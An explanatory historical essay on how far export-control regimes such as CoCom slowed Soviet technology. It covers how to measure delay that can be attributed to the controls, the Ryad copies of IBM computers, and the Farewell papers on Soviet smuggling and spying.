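# How well past technology denial regimes slowed their targets, and for how long

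## What is a technology denial regime, and how is the delay it causes measured?

A technology denial regime is a set of rules that one or more states use to keep listed goods, know-how or services from a rival. The modern practice dates from 1949, when the US Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Supplier states later founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987), and after the Cold War they replaced CoCom with the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement (1996). Since 2018 the United States has also restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, including those that train AI models. Much of what these regimes cover is dual-use, meaning it has both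 civilian and military uses, such as a computer that can run a payroll or simulate the flight of a warhead.

Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* covers the years 1949 to 1989. It describes how NATO governments concluded in the early 1950s that they could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional arms, and chose to rely on better weapons. That strategy committed them to denying the Soviet bloc the technology behind those weapons and, because no single advantage would last, to developing new generations of it.

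Technology denial differs from sanctions, although the two often overlap. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes trade sanctions, which a state imposes to change a particular target's behaviour, from export controls, which serve security and non-proliferation and traditionally apply to all recipients. CoCom had named targets, so it does not fit the last part of that description well. But it aimed to impede Soviet military capabilities, as Førland argued in a 1991 work summarised in Kline and Hwang's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), and it did not seek to change Moscow's behaviour. A sanction succeeds if the target gives way, but a denial regime can succeed without any concession if the technology arrives later or costs the target much more.

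Few specialists expect a denial regime to keep a technology from a determined government permanently. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes the middle ground in the American debate of the time as holding that controls work as long as they delay acquisition or make it difficult and expensive, because a government that wants an item badly enough will eventually find another supplier or build it. Kline and Hwang, after surveying decades of research, likewise call export controls "a delaying measure, not a permanent solution".

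### How denial works

A government starts with a control list, which describes in technical detail the items that need permission to be exported. When deciding whether to list a dual-use item, the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether doing so would be useful. It also considers how many suppliers exist and how widely ordinary industry uses the item. A part that dozens of firms make for civilian factories is a poor candidate for control, even if it would be useful in a weapons programme.

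An exporter of a listed item must apply to its own government for a licence. Officials consider who will use the item and for what, then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Licensing can cover a large share of trade. Wallerstein and Snyder cite a National Academies panel which estimated that the US exported about $62 billion of dual-use manufactures under licence in 1985, roughly 40 percent of all its manufactured exports. Governments can also stop goods that appear on no list. Since 2004, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to require a licence for any item that a buyer may intend for a nuclear explosive programme.

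A long control list can still cover the wrong things. CoCom's controls at first concentrated on finished products. In 1976 a US Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy argued that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more, as did complete factories and keystone equipment, meaning machines that let an owner with only a few of them make many other things. Congress endorsed the recommendation in 1979. The reasoning is that buying a chipmaking machine may let a rival supply itself for years, whereas buying chips gives it only those chips.

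One country's refusal to sell achieves little if a firm in another country will sell the same thing, so a regime needs partner states that apply the same list. CoCom was not based on a treaty and made decisions by consensus. Grimmett (2006) notes in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* that this gave each member a veto over any other member's sale of a controlled item, and that the United States was the member most likely to use it. A state with a large enough role in the supply chain can also impose re-export controls, which continue to cover a product, or things made with it, after it leaves the country of origin.

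Enforcement stays with national authorities. Customs officers inspect cargo, investigators trace front companies, and courts punish violators. CoCom had no independent legal existence, so the strength of its decisions depended on each member's laws and agencies, which Grimmett reports varied considerably.

A target can get around the rules in four ways. Diversion is the illegal shipment of controlled goods to a forbidden user, often through third countries. Spying brings in designs and know-how, and sometimes hardware. Indigenous substitution is when the target builds for itself what it cannot buy. Allied defection is when a partner state or its firms sell what the partners had agreed to withhold, either openly or through lax enforcement. These methods tend to reduce a delay at different speeds. Diverted goods can arrive within months, though often in small numbers, while a domestic industry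 takes years to build but can then supply as much as the target wants. Stolen designs help only a country with enough absorptive capacity, the ability to copy, mass-produce and improve technology it has obtained.

### The main regimes

| Regime | Dates | Target | What it denied or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | Soviet Union and its allies; also China | Arms, nuclear items, and dual-use goods such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery |
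| ChinCom | Korean War to 1957, then part of CoCom | China | Similar goods, under stricter limits than for the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 onward | No named state; most refusals concern countries with nuclear plants outside international inspection | Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing equipment, nuclear material; related dual-use goods from 1992 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 onward | No named state | Long-range rockets and drones, their main parts and factories; related dual-use goods |
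| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 onward | No named state | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, with each member deciding its own sales |
| US chip controls | 2018 onward | China: single firms first, then its chip industry as a whole | Advanced AI chips and memory, chip-design software, chipmaking machines |

CoCom, ChinCom and the chip controls each target a rival. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* describes a "China Differential", restrictions that ChinCom, an offshoot of CoCom, placed on China but that CoCom did not apply to the Soviet Union. The nuclear, missile and Wassenaar rules do not name a rival, and Russia belongs to all three groups. For these regimes, one has to measure the delay separately for each country that sought the technology.

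India's 1974 nuclear test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group by showing that a country could turn technology supplied for peaceful purposes into a bomb. The Group's main tool is a requirement that states without nuclear weapons accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities before they can buy the most sensitive items. The Missile Technology Control Regime is strictest about complete rockets and drones that exceed 300 kilometres' range and 500 kilograms' payload. The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), the fact sheet that announced the policy, describes it as a way to limit nuclear proliferation by restricting the means of delivering a warhead other than manned aircraft. Space launchers use virtually the same technology as missiles, and members judge launcher sales case by case.

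The Wassenaar Arrangement, unlike CoCom, leaves each government to decide alone whether a given sale goes ahead. Its 42 participating states have agreed to maintain national export controls on everything in two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. They have also agreed to report arms transfers, as well as transfers and refusals of certain dual-use goods, every six months. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on what CoCom's history implies for controls on China, concludes that the arrangement does not oblige members to restrict the listed items and works mainly as a forum for exchanging information. That is right if "restrict" means "refuse", since members may approve any listed export, but they have still agreed to control all of them.

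No member can veto another's sale, either. When one government refuses to license a sensitive dual-use export, a second may approve it, a practice known as undercutting. If the second government licenses an essentially identical item within three years of the refusal, its only duty, according to Grimmett, is to tell the other members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The United States proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is stricter because its members consult the government that refused before they approve the same dual-use transfer.

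Because Wassenaar works by consensus, Russia has also been able to veto additions to the lists. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook chapter, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, reports that a growing number of states and the European Union have responded by adopting the blocked controls outside the arrangement. The United States took a similar course with China, which is neither a Wassenaar member nor an agreed target of the arrangement, by basing its chip controls on its own law and separate understandings with a few allies.

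### Measuring the delay

The technology gap is the time between the leader having a capability and the target having it, whatever the cause. Lead time is the same interval seen from the leader's side. The attributable delay is the part of the gap that exists because of the denial regime and would vanish without it:

*attributable delay = date the target got the capability − date it would have got it without controls*

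In a hypothetical case, the leader gets a device in 1970 and the target gets it in 1979. Without controls, the target would have had it in 1976, because its industry was already behind and its government was slow to pay for imports. The gap is therefore nine years, but the attributable delay is three. This measure counts only time, so if the controls had tripled the price and the target had still got the device in 1976, the delay would be zero.

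People often credit the whole gap to the controls, which in this case would triple their effect. They make this mistake because both devices have known dates, whereas no event marks 1976. The same mistake can be very misleading about CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that controls probably mattered, but names Soviet economic inefficiency, above all the failure to absorb and spread foreign technology, as perhaps the most important cause of the gap.

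Critics of controls are prone to a different error, which is to take one smuggled item as proof that a regime failed. If success required that no forbidden item ever arrived, no regime would pass. One unit is also seldom enough. An air force needs guidance sets by the hundred, and an AI developer needs chips by the thousand. So the delay in getting a first unit has to be kept apart from the delay in getting a useful quantity. Suppose that in the invented case the target needs 500 devices, and that 1979 is the year it has them all:

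| | Leader | Target | Target without controls | Gap | Attributable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1968 | 1973 | 1971 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 500 units | 1970 | 1979 | 1976 | 9 years | 3 years |

The target's agents smuggle in one device in 1973, its engineers copy it, and a factory finishes the five-hundredth in 1979. The armed forces get their 500 devices three years later than they would have without the controls, although an observer in 1973 might well have declared the controls useless. If the factory would have needed until 1981 with nothing to copy, the controls alone would have delayed the target by five years, and the smuggled device shortened that delay by two. The attributable delay is always what remains after leaks of this kind.

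For some technologies, such as keystone equipment, the date of the first unit is nearly all that matters, since a single machine may set the date at which everything made with it becomes available. Denial can also move the dates of the first unit and of a useful quantity in opposite directions. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, a paper on Soviet difficulties with Western technology, judged that an individual Soviet user could probably save time by importing a product, but that widespread use across the economy might come faster with development at home. Soviet engineers seldom began the research needed to build an imported technology into their own products until a prototype factory had run the import. If that is right, a ban on imports could delay the first unit but bring the useful quantity forward, making the attributable delay for quantity negative.

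The value of a delay also depends on how fast the leader improves the device. If the leader releases a new generation every three years, a three-year delay leaves the target one generation further behind than it would otherwise have been. If the leader releases one every eighteen months, the same delay leaves the target two generations further behind. If the leader stops improving the device, a delay only makes the target catch up later.

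Calculating the delay depends on when the target would have acquired the technology without controls, which nobody can observe. In Kline and Hwang's summary, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) similarly urged scholars to ask how the target of sanctions would have behaved without them. One can estimate the date indirectly from how quickly the target acquired comparable unrestricted technology, how quickly a similar country that was free to buy the same item got it, or the schedule the target's planners had set before the controls began. Each method can mislead. Planners are often optimistic, and governments tend to restrict the items that are hardest to make, so unrestricted ones may be a poor guide.

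Any error in the estimated date without controls changes the attributable delay by the same number of years. If the best evidence puts that date between 1974 and 1978, the attributable delay is between one and five years, while the gap is still exactly nine.

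## How far did CoCom hold back Soviet technology?

CoCom's members tried for more than four decades to keep advanced equipment from the Soviet Union. American agencies repeatedly estimated how far Soviet industry trailed the West, but almost all of their figures measure the whole technology gap, not the part CoCom caused. Estimating that part requires knowing what the committee stopped, because its members let a good deal through.

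### What CoCom stopped and what it allowed

The founding governments finished setting up CoCom in November 1949 and probably never put their agreement in writing. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study, describes a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow whatever licensing rules the whole group accepted. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953. Members kept the proceedings secret, and some might have had to leave if publicity had stirred up opposition at home or exposed conflicts with their laws.

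Middle-ranking diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris in continuous session. They kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and nearly all the arguments concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items on that list without the committee's permission. They could sell a second group up to a fixed quantity, and a third group freely if they reported the sale and monitored how the buyer used the goods. Cupitt and McIntyre, whose figures the chapter reproduces, estimate that there were 86 embargoed items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, 170 by August 1954 and 149 by March 1976. These counts are a crude measure, since a single entry can cover a whole class of machines.

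A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request a one-time exception. Delegates considered the requests every week, and each member had to agree. They usually did, refusing 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, most of it for computers. Although Washington had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, American firms made about half the requests because they were often the only suppliers of the computers that Soviet-bloc buyers wanted.

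The approval rate makes CoCom look more lenient than it was. Firms have little reason to apply for a sale that they expect governments to refuse, and governments often kept awkward cases away from the committee. Members could also defy a refusal by declaring a national interest, but they did so only about a dozen times in 30 years. Enforcement was the larger weakness, and American businesspeople complained that it was looser in other member countries. A commonly cited example was a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought had probably helped Soviet chipmakers.

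The 1976 Bucy report argued that manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished goods, and this changed what Washington tried to stop. The Defense Department responded with a Military Critical Technologies List of fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that this blurred the line between civilian and military exports. Officials can ask who will drive a truck, but the know-how for making computers is useful to every factory. Bucy's task force even thought that computers for ordinary commercial use should be controlled, because wide experience with them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.

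Evidence from the 1980s only partly supported the new emphasis. A panel of the National Academies, in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), agreed that losing a few units of most products had little military significance. American firms that set up factories abroad needed considerable time to duplicate their own products, even when they had every process detail and all the equipment. The Defense Department, however, reported in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) that Soviet agencies obtained more equipment than know-how and could use the equipment sooner. It concluded that protecting dual-use products was just as important. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because much of the equipment was for making and testing other goods, and Bucy had wanted to control keystone equipment too.

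### Estimates of the Soviet gap

*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Because the estimate covers the whole lead, controls delayed Soviet electronics by at most five years if it is right, and by less if Soviet industry would have trailed anyway. Mountain was also assessing his own programme. Shortly afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had allowed Soviet engineers to put integrated circuits into military equipment sooner than expected.

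By contrast, the Defense Department later estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics, the technology of computer chips, shrank from ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s to four to six a decade later. In its 1985 paper, the department also described a Soviet effort, backed by enormous spending, that had narrowed the lead in nearly all key technologies, "particularly microelectronics".

Two years later the National Academies panel, which had access to intelligence material, concluded that the Soviet Union was on average about five to ten years behind the West in most types of dual-use technology and did not appear to be closing the gap. In *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a second panel put the lag at five to ten years or more. It reported that the United States was ahead in 15 of 20 militarily related technology areas in 1990, up from 13 in 1986, although the Soviet Union had for the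 first time taken the lead in two.

The Defense Department's and the Academies' findings conflict partly because the Department's figures cover only chips, while the Academies' panel averaged over many technologies. The lead in chips could have shrunk while the overall lead held steady. But the two probably also measured chips differently.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (March 1985) compared the dates on which American and Soviet makers first delivered equivalent civilian products. By that test, Soviet industry was four to six years behind in microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations, and three to five years behind in memory chips. These figures are close to the Defense Department's estimate for the mid-1980s. But the CIA added that counting production volume and quality would lengthen the American lead in computer technology by at least several years. Firms outside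 the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

A year later the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind, according to *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article by the American diplomat Merton. Soviet laboratories and factories could therefore be about five years behind in producing the first copy of a chip while the whole industry was eight or nine years behind. The Academies' range describes the lag of the industry as a whole.

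| Estimate | What it measured | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | American lead in electronics | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department, mid-1980s | Western lead in microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 in the mid-1980s |
| CIA, March 1985 | First delivery of equivalent microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| CIA, March 1985 | First delivery of equivalent memory chips | 3–5 years |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductor industry as a whole | 8–9 years |
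| National Academies, 1987 | Average for most dual-use technology | 5–10 years, not closing |
| National Academies, 1991 | Average for most key technologies | At least 5–10 years |

The claim that the lead had halved also depends on the starting figure. A lead of ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure of two to five years in 1978, which also came from the Defense Department. It is also hard to reconcile with the CIA's chart of Soviet microprocessors, which shows nine copies of American designs appearing three to seven years after the originals. The lag did not shorten as the chips became newer. If the department's earlier figure described the state of Soviet industry and its later one described first copies, the lead would have seemed to halve even if nothing had changed, and the department's 1985 paper does not rule this out.

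The Defense Department may not have written that paper. Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, mailed out copies and noted in the accompanying letter that the paper did not identify the organisation behind it, but that the reader "may find the graphics and style familiar". If he was hinting at his own agency, the CIA published two rather different accounts in the same year. In March its analysts expected the American lead in computers to grow for the rest of the decade, because Western and Japanese advances were overwhelming Soviet progress. Even according to the September paper, Western technology gave Soviet forces better weapons but left the basic time needed to field advanced weapons about the same, which fits poorly with the paper's main message.

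For Soviet industry as a whole, the Academies' finding is the more reliable one, but it does not extend to weapons in service. The 1987 panel found that many Soviet weapons in the field were as modern as their Western counterparts because the government gave military production high priority. Western weapons often contained technology older than what a civilian customer could buy. The CIA similarly judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for urgent projects that needed only a few, and that shortages affected everyone else.

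### Copying IBM

Computers are the best-documented case, because Soviet planners chose to follow one American product line and the CIA tracked the results. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, while Soviet users had many incompatible models and little software to share. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), copying System/360 would save development time and resources and give Soviet users access to the many programs already written for IBM machines. Planners may also have hoped that better relations with Western Europe would make the necessary know-how easier to obtain.

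The date of the decision is uncertain, and it affects how much of the delay can be attributed to export controls. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, a journal of the RAND research organisation, recalled that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision almost exactly ten years earlier. The official history placed it in December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed a cooperation agreement with its East European allies. A history on computer-museum.ru describes a 1966 report by a leading Moscow computer institute that already praised System/360. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) accepts 1969 as the year of the final decision, but concludes that engineers must have started earlier because prototypes were under test in 1971. Soviet officials seem to have spent up to five years settling on a plan they had favoured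 since the mid-1960s, and Western export controls can hardly explain that part of the lag.

The result was the Ryad series, also known as the Unified System. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Goodman and Davis, 1978) describes it as effectively a reverse engineering of System/360, backward by the Western and Japanese standards of the day but of considerable importance to the bloc. Soviet agents had secretly obtained some IBM machines in the mid-to-late 1960s, but the CIA's 1980 study found that IBM's published and proprietary documents had helped the designers more than taking apart the hardware had.

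| IBM series | First IBM machines | First Ryad equivalents | Lag by first delivery, according to the CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1964–65 | 1972 | 7–8 years |
| System/370 | 1970–71 | 1977 | 7–8 years |

Copying therefore kept the gap in first deliveries roughly constant. The designers could not copy an IBM generation until it appeared, and they took about as long to copy the second as the first. Soviet copies of American minicomputers came sooner, four to six years after the originals. The lag was longer for supercomputers: the first American commercial model reached a customer in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985.

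Large-scale production lagged much further behind than the first deliveries. A senior planning official had hinted in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryad computers would be available during the five-year plan that ended in 1975. The Soviet bloc built about 1,700, and most were the smaller models. They ran more slowly than designed and had about a quarter of the planned memory. Taking account of quantity, quality and price, the CIA estimated that ordinary Soviet users were eleven to twelve years behind, about four years more than the delivery dates suggest.

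Copying IBM's software was supposed to save a great deal of work, but its lowest-level control code proved practically useless because it was written for circuits that ran at different speeds from the Soviet ones. Engineers had to write their own for each model. They could adapt more of the operating system, the software that manages the machine. But Western experts quoted in the CIA's 1980 study judged that adapting it took about as long as IBM had needed to write it. Copying still reduced the risk of choosing a bad design, and in some cases it saved time and staff.

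Copying also tied future Soviet machines to IBM's choices. In 1980 the CIA forecast that Soviet users, who had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, would by the late 1980s be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of roughly fifteen years. However, the delivery dates for the second Ryad generation do not show the lag growing. Nobody can say whether an original Soviet design would have done better, because Soviet industry was already far behind when it chose to copy.

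East Germany, working on the same project, did much better. Its engineers dismantled an IBM computer and spent at least 7,000 person-years copying it. Their machine was reliable and, unlike the Soviet models, could run an IBM operating system without modification. CoCom's restrictions covered both countries, so the difference points to engineering skill and organisation. But the CIA attributed much of the East German success to close cooperation with West German manufacturers, so better access to Western technology may explain the difference instead.

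### How much of the gap came from the controls

Even when CoCom did not prevent a purchase, Soviet industry could struggle to use the technology. In the mid-1970s a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union a complete factory for plated-wire memory, which keeps its data when the power fails and resists radiation. The CIA reported that the firm handed over the plant, in Yerevan, Armenia, in December 1976, with enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build duplicates. The plant was meant to make 120 million bits a year, more than the equivalent Japanese factories produced. In its first eighteen months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of the planned amount. The cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the equipment. The Japanese firm itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

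The Soviet Union also made poor use of smaller purchases. Merton recounts that Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them idle years later, while 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe ministries and factories bidding against each other for the same foreign machines. A truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to buy the same IBM computer.

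The CIA's 1985 assessment traced the Soviet computer lag to domestic causes. Planners could not adjust quickly when a design changed, so new products often ran short of components. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what colleagues elsewhere had done. Managers had little to gain from taking risks on new technology and had to meet production quotas, often at the expense of quality. Design institutes worked apart from factories, which sometimes had to redesign a product before they could make it. Some officials also feared that widespread computers would loosen the state's grip on information. The assessment did not list export controls as a cause, but it did say that obtaining complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West had let the Soviet Union narrow particular gaps, at least for a time.

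Détente, the easing of East–West relations in the 1970s, offers a rough test of whether export controls caused the Soviet technology gap. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study for the Hoover Institution, point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, yet the gap persisted throughout. They conclude that Soviet organisation probably mattered more than the controls, arguing that denying a country more technology makes little difference if it cannot absorb what it already has.

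The dates of the Ryad computers suggest that export controls did not cause most of the lag behind IBM. Soviet engineers did much of the work on the first generation before any relaxation of the controls could have had much effect, and they developed the second during détente. Both generations arrived seven to eight years after IBM's. If the controls had caused most of the lag, the second generation's lag should have been noticeably shorter.

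Even so, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the relaxation was modest. The number of items on CoCom's embargo list fell only from 156 in September 1969 to 149 in March 1976. Approved exceptions grew rapidly but from a tiny base, and the computers they covered in 1975 were worth $147 million. By official figures, Soviet factories produced computers worth about 2.9 billion rubles that year, when a ruble was officially worth more than a dollar. Even if every approved machine had gone to the Soviet Union, they would have equalled only about 5 percent of domestic output. Less powerful computers needed no exception, so total imports were larger, but trade was still far from free. Levin and colleagues note that farm goods made up 85 percent of commerce between the two countries.

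The détente comparison is also hard to interpret because the effects of imports could take years to appear. A Soviet factory that imported a production line in 1974 might not have had a competitive product until the early 1980s, when the rules were stricter. Western technology was also advancing faster, so a constant lag of seven or eight years could mean either that imports made no difference or that they kept Soviet industry from falling further behind. The comparison makes it unlikely that controls were the main cause of the gap, but it cannot show that they had no effect.

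Levin and colleagues mainly criticise broad controls. They accept that a short list of highly specialised items can delay access to particular technologies, and they consider narrow controls on militarily sensitive technology necessary. But the weak absorption they describe can also make controls more effective, because an industry that seldom improves on what it buys needs a steady supply of new foreign models and is more vulnerable when the supply stops. The Defense Department took roughly this view in 1985, when it described Soviet military industry as adequate for the present but dependent on the West for each new step.

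Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt the Soviet Union. According to the Defense Department's paper, which drew on Soviet documents, Soviet agencies at least partly met only about a third of the defence industry's requests for Western equipment and documents each year. Merton considers Moscow's hard lobbying against the restrictions the strongest indirect evidence. It shows that Soviet leaders thought the controls were hurting them, though the controls might have cost them money and effort more than time. The widest gap the CIA found was about a decade, in high-performance disk storage, and Soviet agencies had spent years trying to obtain the Western methods for making such disks. But disks were difficult to manufacture with or without foreign help, so the size of that gap is weak evidence for the effect of denial.

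*Hard Then, Harder Now* calls Philip Hanson's study of Soviet acquisition of Western technology authoritative. Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay their progress. In 1986, CIA analysts said only that controls were "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap, and they put more blame on Soviet production and management. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but they also call its results mixed and say the critical Soviet weakness was in what happened to technology after it arrived.

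Hanson and the CIA may both be right. Hanson was judging military capability, and the military sector absorbed technology better than the rest of the Soviet system. Military buyers, for instance, had first choice of the better chips, and Ryad factories got what was left. A missile plant was more likely than a civilian plant to have made good use of a denied machine, so the denial probably delayed the missile plant more. But the evidence is thin. The Academies' panel found that intelligence agencies could rarely say with any certainty that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development.

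The Ryad programme gives a rough sense of scale. Planners wanted production to begin in 1970, but it began in late 1972, a delay the CIA rounded to about three years. Much of the slippage came from shortages of integrated circuits and outdated production methods, which freely imported chipmaking equipment might have eased. If the controls had caused the whole delay, they would have accounted for about three years of a seven- or eight-year lag. Their true effect could have been smaller, because Soviet mismanagement must have caused some of the slippage, or larger, because planners set the 1970 target with the embargo already in force and might have aimed for an earlier date without it. An attributable delay of one to three years in electronics, within a gap of five to ten, fits the evidence reasonably well, but this is an inference, as nobody has measured the delay. In the civilian economy,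 where imported machines often stood idle, the delay could have been close to zero.

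## How much did smuggling and spying undo?

CoCom plausibly delayed Soviet electronics by one to three years, and the delay would have been longer if Soviet agencies had not stolen, smuggled and bought technology that CoCom's members meant to withhold. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave the West detailed Soviet records of what the agencies had obtained. These records are better evidence of how much technology got through than of how much it helped Soviet industry, which had not matched American technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* reports that Reagan administration officials thought it had, and that the records explained how such a faulty economy had caught up so quickly.

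### What the Farewell papers recorded

The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, collected requests for Western equipment and documents from 12 industrial ministries. It assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) and other agencies, and set aside about half a billion rubles a year (roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power) to pay for what they found. The agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980.

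The 1987 National Academies panel estimated that Soviet agencies met half of all requests for Western technology. Its main published source, the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), gives about a third a year, even counting requests met only in part. Both could be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list and agencies could fill them later. But the panel may also have confused its figure with another in the Defense paper, which reports that half of the *met* requests came from two industries, electronics and communications equipment.

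The best-known number from the Farewell papers has a similar problem. The Academies' panel wrote that about 70 percent of the items acquired were subject to export controls. In the Defense paper, that figure covers only the items Soviet officials judged most significant, and it includes items that were classified or under some other government control. Only 5 to 10 percent of the requests that were met fell in this top group, or 175 to 350 over five years. Soviet agencies also gathered about 100,000 documents a year, about nine in ten of them unclassified. Government controls therefore covered most of what the Soviet Union valued highly but only a minority of everything it collected.

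Western material helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s, according to the Department of Defense. Engineers skipped or shortened stages of work in more than a thousand of them and changed their technical approach in about a hundred. They saved up to two years on projects that were well under way and up to five on projects at an early stage. In one of the most successful cases, documents on the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years and $55 million in research on their next generation of fighter radars.

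Soviet officials made these estimates, and the Academies' panel warned that they may have inflated their successes to impress their superiors. The Department of Defense thought the estimates of financial savings were, if anything, too low, because they seemed to leave out capital costs. Even if the estimates are accurate, saving five years on a radar's design did not necessarily put a fighter into service five years sooner, since fielding an advanced weapon took about as long as before.

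### Spying, smuggling and legal purchase

Senior Western intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that spying contributed most to Soviet military capability, followed at some distance by diversion and then by purchases of uncontrolled technology. The panel defined spying as covert efforts to get classified information about military systems. Export controls do nothing to stop it, because spies take the information without applying for a licence. Some of the worst losses came from spying, including radar that lets a fighter find and attack aircraft flying below it.

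Much of the time saving reported in the Farewell papers is therefore weak evidence of how well export controls worked. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft in California, spied for Polish intelligence between 1978 and 1981. The Department of Defense judged that his information advanced Soviet technology by about five years, and a tighter CoCom list would not have prevented any of that.

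Export controls can still make stolen documents less useful. The Department of Defense found that the Soviets were strong in basic research but weak in design, testing and preparing devices for mass production. A stolen drawing does not supply the machines that make the part. This may be why Soviet agencies wanted equipment as well as blueprints, and much of that equipment had to be shipped across a border. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a CIA official, Jan Herring, as saying that illegally acquired microelectronics equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars "doesn't go out of this country in a diplomatic pouch".

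The ranking of the channels is less certain than it looks. The KGB, the GRU and their East European partners met 60 to 70 percent of the Soviet requests and about 90 percent of the most important ones, but these figures don't show what methods they used. If a GRU officer bought a controlled machine through a front company, the purchase counted as an intelligence success, although it was also a diversion. The Academies' panel asked intelligence agencies to separate the two more carefully.

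By 1990, diversion and legal purchases in countries outside CoCom had come to account for most successful acquisitions, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991). More of what the Soviet Union needed was dual-use by then, and such goods were often easier and cheaper to buy than to steal. The 1991 panel counted successes, whereas the officials in 1987 ranked channels by military value, so the two findings together suggest that spying brought in fewer items of greater military value.

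Smuggling also supplied whole industries. A second Soviet programme, which the Ministry of Foreign Trade ran with the intelligence services, bought production equipment in bulk. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of it uncontrolled. It also imported finished chips, perhaps as many as 100 million a year, and hundreds of tons of purified silicon for making chips, which was legal to buy until 1980 and smuggled afterwards. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions.

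The Department of Defense attributed most of the progress in Soviet chipmaking to the diverted equipment. That is probably right, but the progress took about a decade of buying and still left the industry as a whole far behind. Dependence on foreign equipment may also have prolonged the lag. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the historian Chris Miller's argument that Western technology had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had copied and equipped a Western-style plant. The Academies' panel similarly thought that relying on generally outdated Western equipment might have preserved or even widened the gap.

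### Seven computers and a set of grinders

The most notorious smuggler of the period was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point reportedly controlled more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 these firms delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars to the Soviet Union. In late 1983 Mueller tried to send seven large VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, through front firms in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

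Soviet engineers wanted the VAX machines for computer-aided design, especially of chips. Galeev and Sastry write that the diversion directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design, but the seizures make a large effect doubtful. A few computers could have helped a design institute work faster, but it would still have needed factories able to make its designs. The case is better evidence that enforcement sometimes worked than that it failed.

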